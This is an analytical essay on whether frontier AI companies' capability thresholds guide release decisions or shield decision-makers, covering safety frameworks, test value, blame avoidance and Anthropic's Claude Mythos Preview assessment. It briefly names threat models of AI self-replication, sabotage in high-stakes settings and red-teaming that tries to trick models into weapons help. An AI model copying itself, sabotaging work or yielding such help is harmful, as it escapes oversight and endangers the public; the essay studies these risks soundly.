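# Capability thresholds for frontier AI models: do they guide release decisions or protect the people who make them?

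## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which the company that makes the model promises to strengthen its protections, and in many cases to delay or stop if it cannot. The company sets out these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that links each threshold to protective measures and names the people who decide. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, test whether new models have reached a threshold, most often in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research.

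### From a test to a safeguard

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the wording. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Known" excludes new pathogens, which fall under a higher threshold. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have found anyway, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021.

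The fixed year stops each company from pointing to its rivals' current chatbots and concluding that its own model adds nothing. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, also prevented this in its first framework by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the experiment that would come closest to settling whether a model can help a novice build a weapon. Researchers would ask reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise to produce and release a particular weapon. They would give some participants the model and the others only resources like search engines and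 textbooks, then see who succeeded.

Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. Most evaluations, at least when Karnofsky wrote, were much simpler, such as a set of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers these worse than a person working without one is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that answers well may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Simple tests can therefore help a company rule out a threshold (show with enough confidence that the model is below it), but they are poor evidence that a model has crossed it.

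A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model that has the ability. In the novice case, the company has to keep users from getting the help from the model by training it to refuse, running filters that catch dangerous requests, or limiting who has access. It also has to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because whoever holds the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without the filters.

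Together, these parts make what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then Y must be in place before training or release continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses almost the same example, in which X is meaningfully assisting novices with such weapons and Y is tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

Crossing a threshold usually makes release conditional rather than forbidding it. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model with and without safeguards, and to base release on the score with safeguards. A model that scored "high" without safeguards could still be released if they lowered its score to "medium". Some companies also leave a buffer, so that the threshold's requirements take effect when evaluations suggest a model is getting close, before anyone has shown that it has crossed the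 threshold.

### How the frameworks began and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the general scheme with several parties during 2023 and published it that September. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

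Anthropic had published the first actual policy a week earlier, on 19 September. It modelled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and placed its current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

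Anthropic acknowledged a weak point in the analogy, which is that the higher AI levels describe systems nobody has built, while the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist. It therefore defined only the next level in detail and promised to define level 4 before training its first level 3 model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four fields: cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In April 2025 the company cut the grades to two thresholds, High and Critical, and moved persuasion out of the framework (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

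Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Karnofsky points out in his primer that, unlike the two earlier policies, the framework did not fix which safeguards went with which level and left that to be decided case by case.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

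Legislators then borrowed from the company frameworks, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached.

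Companies keep rewriting the policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and by July its policy had reached version 3.4. The upper thresholds are also no longer hypothetical. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had met a Critical threshold, the one for cyberattack, for the first time.

### Capability, risk and computing power

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with two other kinds of limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the clearest account of the differences.

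A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Older industries have them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

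A model's capability, such as whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, is only one part of the risk that someone will do so. That risk also depends on how many people want to, whether they can get access, and how well prepared the rest of society is. Developers do not always keep the two separate in their terminology. OpenAI called its 2023 levels risk thresholds, though it defined them by what a model can do. Google DeepMind's current threshold for weapons depends on whether the model's help to actors with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Applying it seems to require a judgment of likelihood, although it is nominally a capability threshold.

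A capability threshold alone does not show how much danger a company is willing to accept, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Anthropic's first policy put a figure on severity (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but gave no probability. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed mostly to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. Thresholds set that way may be too strict if other obstacles would prevent the harm anyway. They may also correspond to quite different levels of risk in different fields, so that a company spends heavily on one danger and neglects a comparable one.

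Companies can't rely on risk thresholds directly, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely chiefly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They would not let a risk estimate or a risk threshold settle a decision alone.

They also worry about incentives. A company that decides what risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate can always decide that this particular risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance prevents this, but gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. The same argument seems to apply to capability thresholds, since a fixed threshold would give the company a stronger reason to seek a test result below it.

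A computing-power threshold is cruder than a capability threshold because it counts only the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting duties at 10²⁶. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, and capability is a rough guide to risk, so the count measures risk only indirectly. But a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

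For that reason, Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. California's law works roughly this way. Computing power helps determine which developers the law covers, and each large developer it covers must then describe its own capability thresholds. A model can therefore exceed the law's computing power threshold without reaching any capability threshold in its developer's framework.

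### What the designers wanted

The people who devised these frameworks gave three main reasons for them. One was to get safeguards built in time. If a company expects its models to reach the novice threshold in two years and has said it will not release them without strong filters, its security team knows what to build and by when, which it could not learn from a general promise to be careful. METR described this as a commitment to succeed at the protective measures if the developer wants to keep scaling up. Karnofsky's primer cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams, including security, had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the level 3 standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists "an internal forcing function" first among the ways the company had hoped its policy would work.

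If-then commitments were also meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about risk. Someone who thinks dangerous models are imminent can accept one, and so can someone who thinks they are decades off, if they ever come. The first expects the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing. But METR said this compromise works only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

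The frameworks were also meant to prepare for regulation. Companies could quickly try out evaluations and safeguards, and governments could later adopt what worked. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for law. It also expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves, but this second expectation has proved less accurate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington policy institute's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most demanding American proposals had failed, while more modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

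All of this assumes that a threshold at least partly constrains the company that wrote it, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment by an advocacy group, judged that the leading companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. A threshold is also supposed to be effective because crossing it has a burdensome consequence, but that consequence gives the company a reason not to find that a model has crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy.

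Suppose a company tests a new model on the novice question, concludes that it falls below the threshold, and releases it. The result may have decided the release, and a worse one would have meant months of work on filters. Or the company may have been set on its release date all along and used the threshold as a respectable reason to keep it. The published documents could look the same in both cases. A single threshold could even serve both purposes, if engineers build safeguards because of it and executives then cite it to justify a release they had already decided on. Have capability thresholds mostly guided release decisions, or mostly justified decisions already made?

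## How can one tell a decision aid from cover?

A threshold is a decision aid if its result can change a company's decision and, on average, improves it. It is cover if someone uses it to justify a decision or deflect blame when the result did not or could not change that decision. Outsiders can't see what executives were thinking when they approved a release, so it helps to start with what a company should do with a test result, which doesn't depend on motives. Medicine has had a formal answer since the 1970s to the equivalent question of what a doctor should do with one.

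### How likely must the danger be?

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill risks treating a healthy person or leaving a sick one untreated. How sure the doctor should be before treating depends on which mistake is worse. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill and needs quick action. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

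The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its derivation. It carries over to AI if "danger" means that a model really has reached a capability threshold, and "acting" means applying the stronger safeguards. Let p be the probability of danger. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the danger is real, which is how much better things turn out with the safeguards than without them. Let C be the net cost of acting when there is no danger. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when

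pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which is a probability. A company needs one to specify how sure it must be before it concludes that a model has not reached a capability threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model released without safeguards does 100 units of harm on average, and that safeguards prevent half of that harm and cost 1 unit. B is the harm that acting prevents, less the cost of acting, so B is 50 − 1 = 49. C is 1, and the action threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The company should add safeguards to any model that has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though most of that work will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the safeguards prevented only a tenth of the same 100 units, B would be 9 and the action threshold would rise to 10%.

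The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not used it widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is still no agreed way to set the threshold, despite several attempts to measure it. Doctors can at least use trials to learn how well a drug works, but nobody can run a trial to measure how many AI-assisted attacks a filter prevents.

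Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that the formula works only if the probability of the disease is independent of how bad its consequences are. A company that defined danger as "the model causes severe harm" would violate this condition and count the harm twice, once in p and once in B. Defining danger as a capability avoids this, which seems a good practical reason to keep capability and risk separate.

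Even with rough inputs, the formula shows that an action threshold should depend only on the stakes. The test result changes p, but it should not change the threshold.

### When is a test worth anything?

A test has value only if at least one possible result would change the best action. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) expresses this as the value of information, which is how well the decision-maker does on average with the test minus how well they would do by choosing the best action without it.

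Suppose that 5% of models like the one in question are dangerous. That is already above the 2% action threshold, so a company without a test should apply the safeguards. All a test can do is show that it may safely skip them. Two figures describe how good the test is. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless models that it clears. In Böttcher and Felder's formula, the value of the test at this starting probability is

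(1 − p) × Sp × C − p × (1 − Se) × B.

The test saves the company from having to protect harmless models, but everyone loses when it clears a dangerous one.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. A test with 80% specificity clears 760 of the harmless ones. The table compares two tests that differ only in sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
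| Dangerous models cleared by mistake | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless models cleared | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 0.65% | 2.6% |
| Average gain per model from skipping safeguards after a negative | 0.515 | −0.22 |

With the more sensitive test, a negative result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.65%, well under 2%, so the company can skip the safeguards. The test is worth about 0.515 units per model, roughly half the cost of the safeguards.

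With the weaker test, a model that tests negative still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. The best action is to apply the safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value for the decision. If the company skips the safeguards after a negative result, it saves 760 units on the harmless models but loses 980 on the 20 dangerous ones, an average loss of 0.22 per model tested. It can still say truthfully that every model released without safeguards passed its test. Skipping safeguards after a negative result would do as well as always applying them if the test's sensitivity were about 69%.

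The weaker test is still useful for some models. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further limits: a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two. If testing is free, the weaker test is useful when the starting probability of danger is between about 0.7% and 3.9%, and the stronger one when it is between about 0.5% and 14%. Any cost of testing narrows these ranges. As a company's models become more capable, the probability of danger could therefore rise above the range in which its test is useful, even if the test stays the same.

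These values all assume that a company without a test would do the right thing, which is doubtful if the company is in a hurry. If it would otherwise release every model without safeguards, even the weaker test is a large improvement, because the company would at least add safeguards to the 30 dangerous models that the test flags. After accounting for the 190 false alarms, the net gain is 1.28 units per model. So a test that adds nothing for a careful company can do a lot of good at a careless one, as long as the company acts on unwelcome results. If it would release the model whatever the test showed, neither test would improve its decision, and the company could use the result only as an excuse.

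### Why organisations gather evidence that changes nothing

Organisations often pay for tests that cannot affect a decision, though on this reasoning nobody should. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, observed that organisations systematically gather more information than they use, and then ask for more. They argued that social norms make the use of information highly symbolic. According to a summary on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), part of their argument is that decision-makers can show they are competent by gathering a lot of information, even if they ignore it when they choose.

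Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, divides the symbolic uses of expertise further, into legitimising and substantiating. An organisation uses expertise instrumentally when it wants to improve what it does. Legitimising use is meant to show that the organisation deserves authority or resources, and substantiating use is meant to support a position it already holds. An AI company uses its evaluations instrumentally if it changes its filters because of them. If it publishes a long account of its testing so that governments will trust it to regulate itself, that is legitimising use. If executives cite a passed test to defend a release they had already decided on, that is substantiating use, which is the closest of the three to what cover means here.

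Boswell also proposes conditions that make each use likely. Organisations that win approval by their results tend to use knowledge to improve them, while those that win it by what they say and by being seen to decide have more use for knowledge as a signal. Boswell's case is the European Commission's directorate for justice and home affairs. National interior ministries carry out immigration policy and hear about it when it fails, but the directorate is far from the effects of its proposals and has to earn credibility through expertise.

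AI companies seem to fall on both sides of this line. If a model is bad at writing code, customers notice within days. But a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a company's safeguards were adequate, since there might have been no catastrophe without them. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company's handling of catastrophic risk mostly by its statements and procedures, and Boswell would expect symbolic use under those conditions. Boswell expects substantiating use in particular where people disagree about a policy but accept that technical evidence should settle the matter. Capability thresholds encourage people to settle arguments over a release with such evidence.

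A company can use thresholds as cover without being dishonest. Boswell notes that symbolic use can become a routine that people follow because it seems the proper thing to do. A company could sincerely run its tests before every launch for years without anyone asking which result would stop the launch.

Fear of blame is a more personal motive. In a review of *The Blame Game* (2010) by the political scientist Christopher Hood, Boerbaitz describes the three strategies that Hood finds among officials. They can manage how a failure looks, by spinning the story or keeping a low profile; arrange for formal responsibility to rest with someone else; or choose ways of working that are hard to fault, such as strict protocols. A threshold could serve any of these purposes. An executive who followed the protocol can answer critics by pointing to it, whether or not it was a good one.

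Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed managers in a large German public administration to find out how common defensive decisions are. They call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. Their opening example is a manager who has already made a decision but hires consultants anyway, to have someone else to blame. In that case the main decision stays the same and the organisation wastes a fee, but in others the manager chooses a worse course of action.

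The researchers asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The 950 respondents gave an average of 2.5. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of the ten were defensive. The researchers consider these figures conservative because people tend to under-report defensive decisions, and because the invitation was passed down the hierarchy by managers, some of whom may have held it back for fear of embarrassing answers. However, the figures come from a single public administration and may not carry over to a technology company.

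Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from rather than looking for a culprit. That was only a correlation, but *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) later tested a related idea in an experiment. In hypothetical scenarios given to 315 managers, defensive decisions increased when a workplace combined untrustworthy leadership with a climate in which people felt unsafe speaking up.

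Defensive decisions can be risky rather than cautious. Artinger and colleagues point to investors before the 2008 financial crisis who followed everyone else in buying assets they believed were overvalued. A safety officer at an AI company could similarly approve a risky release if the model had passed the usual tests and rivals had released something similar, because refusing would then be the choice that needed defending.

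### When protection from blame is useful

But a fixed rule can also protect someone who wants to slow down, such as an evaluator whose test flags a model a week before launch. In the worked example, the better test flags 235 models in every thousand, and 190 of those, about four in five, are harmless. The evaluator is still right to insist on safeguards, but if the model was harmless and there was no rule, colleagues will remember the evaluator as the person who delayed a product for nothing. Under a rule, the evaluator is only doing what the company promised to do, and an executive who wants to launch anyway has to break that promise openly.

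The survey of German managers offers some indirect support. Of the examples of defensive decisions that participants gave, 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager hired a less qualified internal candidate over an outside one because superiors pressed for it. A written rule about qualifications might have helped that manager resist, though the researchers did not test this.

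Hood makes a similar point about government. An agency director who hands powers to an advisory board after a failure may be trying to avoid blame next time or to run the agency better. Hood argues that this can be a false choice, because the board may serve both purposes. Boerbaitz is less satisfied, because a theory of blame avoidance should be able to identify it, and motives are very hard to establish.

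On the policy question, I think Hood is right that a release decision is no worse for also protecting somebody's career. But an executive who skips the safeguards after a negative result on the weaker test can cite the rule in their defense as confidently as the evaluator can. Whether protection from blame helps therefore depends on whether the rule prescribes the better action, and whether it protects someone who delays a release after an unwelcome result as reliably as someone who releases after a welcome one.

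### Six signs

An outsider can't observe motives and so has to look at conduct. Boswell did this for the Commission by listing the conduct one would expect under each use of knowledge. For instance, officials who want to learn from research take a close interest in it, while those who want support for a position care about the findings but not the details of the method. The same approach, together with the arithmetic, suggests six signs that a capability threshold is working as a decision aid.

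1. The company wrote the threshold before it saw the result. The action threshold depends only on the stakes, so there is no need to wait for the test. A date on a document is not enough, however. If the wording is so loose that almost any result could count as a pass, the company is still choosing the threshold afterwards.

2. A different result would have led to a different act. This comes closest to the definition of a decision aid, and it is the hardest to check, because only one result ever occurs. Outsiders can look at whether earlier unwelcome results led to delays or new safeguards, and at whether the schedule left any time to respond to one. A company that applies strong safeguards whatever the test shows will also lack this sign, but harmlessly. With a weak test, that is the right policy.

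3. The company publishes unwelcome results. On Boswell's account, an organisation that uses knowledge to improve its work doesn't much care who is watching, while one that uses it to support a position publicises it selectively. Publishing a lot is therefore poor evidence of anything. It is more informative if the company lists its planned tests in advance, so that readers can see when one is missing. Some details about weapons have to stay secret, but the company can usually still disclose whether the model did well.

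4. The threshold does not loosen when a model comes near it. There can be honest reasons to change one, such as new evidence about the harm. But better or cheaper safeguards should lower the action threshold, so honest revisions ought to make it stricter at least some of the time. Small revisions matter a great deal near the boundary. In the example, the weaker test's negative result left a 2.6% chance of danger, which was too high. If the company cut its estimate of B from 49 to 37, the action threshold would rise just above that figure and the same result would justify skipping the safeguards.

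5. Someone without a stake in the release makes the determination, the formal judgment on whether the model has crossed. An outsider does not automatically qualify. The consultants in the German researchers' example were outsiders, and their job was to take the blame for a decision that someone else had made. The judge should gain nothing from a launch, and should not have to fear losing the next contract after an unwelcome finding.

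6. The company explains its overrides in both directions. An override is a decision that departs from what the threshold prescribes, and it can be correct. If a company's rule allowed release after a negative result on the weaker test, the right decision would be to override the rule and apply the safeguards. Unexplained exceptions that always favour release suggest cover. The stricter ones need explaining too, because a company may hold a model back for commercial reasons and present the delay as caution.

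These signs concern how a company uses its test, and they can all be present when the test is too weak. A company could fix its threshold in advance, publish every result, appoint an independent judge and obey each finding, and still lose 0.22 units per model because its test misses 40% of the dangerous models. An outsider would need to know the test's error rate and have some idea of how likely the danger was before the test to detect this.

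## How does a test result become a release decision?

People at the company have discretion at every step from testing to release. Staff choose which dangers to test for, interpret the results, declare whether the model has crossed a threshold, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Executives then approve or refuse the release.

The companies describe the steps from test result to release decision in their safety frameworks. Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on 2 December 2026. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new framework. OpenAI was still classifying a new model under the Preparedness Framework in September.

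### The wording of the thresholds

A company starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI system to cause what harm, and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability that could cause it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models.

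These choices can remove a danger from the system before anyone runs a test. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet the conditions. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. The four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

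Most thresholds are described in words, not numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if, with tools but no human help, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in *many hardened* real ..." (emphasis added). A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal.

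OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be, so two evaluators could agree about every exploit a model produced and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. When OpenAI applied the threshold in September, it paraphrased the condition as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems", which is no more precise.

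Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model might match a leading specialist at combining published research but be much worse at recognising which plan will fail. Whether that model substitutes for the specialist is a matter of judgment. Anthropic narrows the question by asking whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes give millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs as an example of "well-resourced", and hundreds of people as an example of a "small number", but neither example is a limit. Anthropic introduced a revised definition in May 2026.

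Numbers appear mainly in the thresholds for automated AI research. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, but Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible. Even this numerical threshold therefore requires a judgment about causes, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

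A developer can have good reasons to leave the wording loose. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It still declines to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. As a result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threshold was set before the result was known.

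### From tests to a written assessment

To find out what a model can do, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. Otherwise a low score might only reflect refusal training, which an attacker may find a way around. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats even that result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

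The version with safeguards matters later, when the developer checks whether the protections hold. OpenAI originally did this by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it called that method flawed and replaced it with separate checks of each safeguard, such as how often experts can trick the model into helping and how quickly staff block a trick once they know about it.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff send the group a Capabilities Report with the scores and any doubts about them. The group can then decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep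 dive". A deep dive can include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The group considers all the evidence together, so a high automated score is a reason to find that the model has crossed the capability threshold but does not settle the matter.

OpenAI can also act before it determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross one. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work in August because it could not rule out a Critical capability.

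Outside evaluators supply evidence but take no part in the release decision. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research, using access to the model and some information from the company. METR was not paid for this work, so it had one less reason to please Anthropic. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This process gave Anthropic some influence over the published wording, though METR could presumably have withheld its approval.

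### Who decides

At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether to release a model after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could still happen and how well each safeguard works. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes. Its standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not say what probability of harm would be low enough.

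The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group. It appoints the group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The executives who want to launch a model therefore choose the people who judge it, and there is an independent check only if the board intervenes.

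*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team behind these assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the safety official in charge of the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. Anthropic does not specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

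The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

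OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic requires its board's approval before it relies on a similar argument, but OpenAI has no such requirement.

The two companies also make different commitments about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards are sufficient, and to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. Anthropic sets out the protections it plans for each threshold, then explains in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, for instance if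 it has a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else. On paper, OpenAI is therefore more constrained once a model is found to have crossed a threshold, but its leadership is also freer to disregard the advisers who make that finding.

Google DeepMind's framework provides for early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. When a test flags a model, the company writes a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve under the 2025 version of the framework. An early warning leaves time to build safeguards. But if the company decides on its response only after the warning, outsiders have less to hold it to than if the framework had specified the safeguards from the start.

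### Claude Mythos Preview and known weapons

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take a lot of judgment, as Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows. A model crosses the threshold in this case if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools of 2023 (*System Card*, 2026).

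Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. The red-teaming and the trials with people took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only version. It concluded from the automated scores that this version was about as capable as the released model.

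More than a dozen experts tested how useful the model was for biological weapons, and two did the same for chemical weapons. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). In a separate trial, PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. For each test, Anthropic stated what result it would consider notable.

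| Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Median rating of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 (met) |
| Protocol trial with biologists | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 (not met) |
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 (met) |
| Virology questions with images | At least the experts' average of 0.221 | 0.574 (met) |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Workable designs that also pass the screening | Not reliably both (not met) |

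The model met three benchmarks and missed two, and Anthropic gave no rule for combining the results. The individual results are also hard to interpret. On one virology task, the model passed the benchmark by a hundredth of a point. The 12 biologists who used the model wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. They also averaged fewer failures than a group using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures, but none of the 12 produced a complete protocol.

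The biologists were also much better trained than the people in the threshold's definition. If they still made four serious mistakes, a novice would probably make more, which suggests that the model could not get a novice through the whole process. But the threshold requires only significant help, and a trial with PhD-level biologists cannot measure how much a novice would gain.

Anthropic concluded that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes this threshold. But it found that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time. Under Anthropic's procedure, the experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged how the results affected the company's latest risk report.

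Anthropic applied protections without waiting for a firmer answer. It used filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, limited who could be exempted from the filters, and maintained its security against theft of the model. It judged these measures at least as strong as those it had previously required for models past the threshold, and sufficient to make the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The system card gives no probability for that phrase either.

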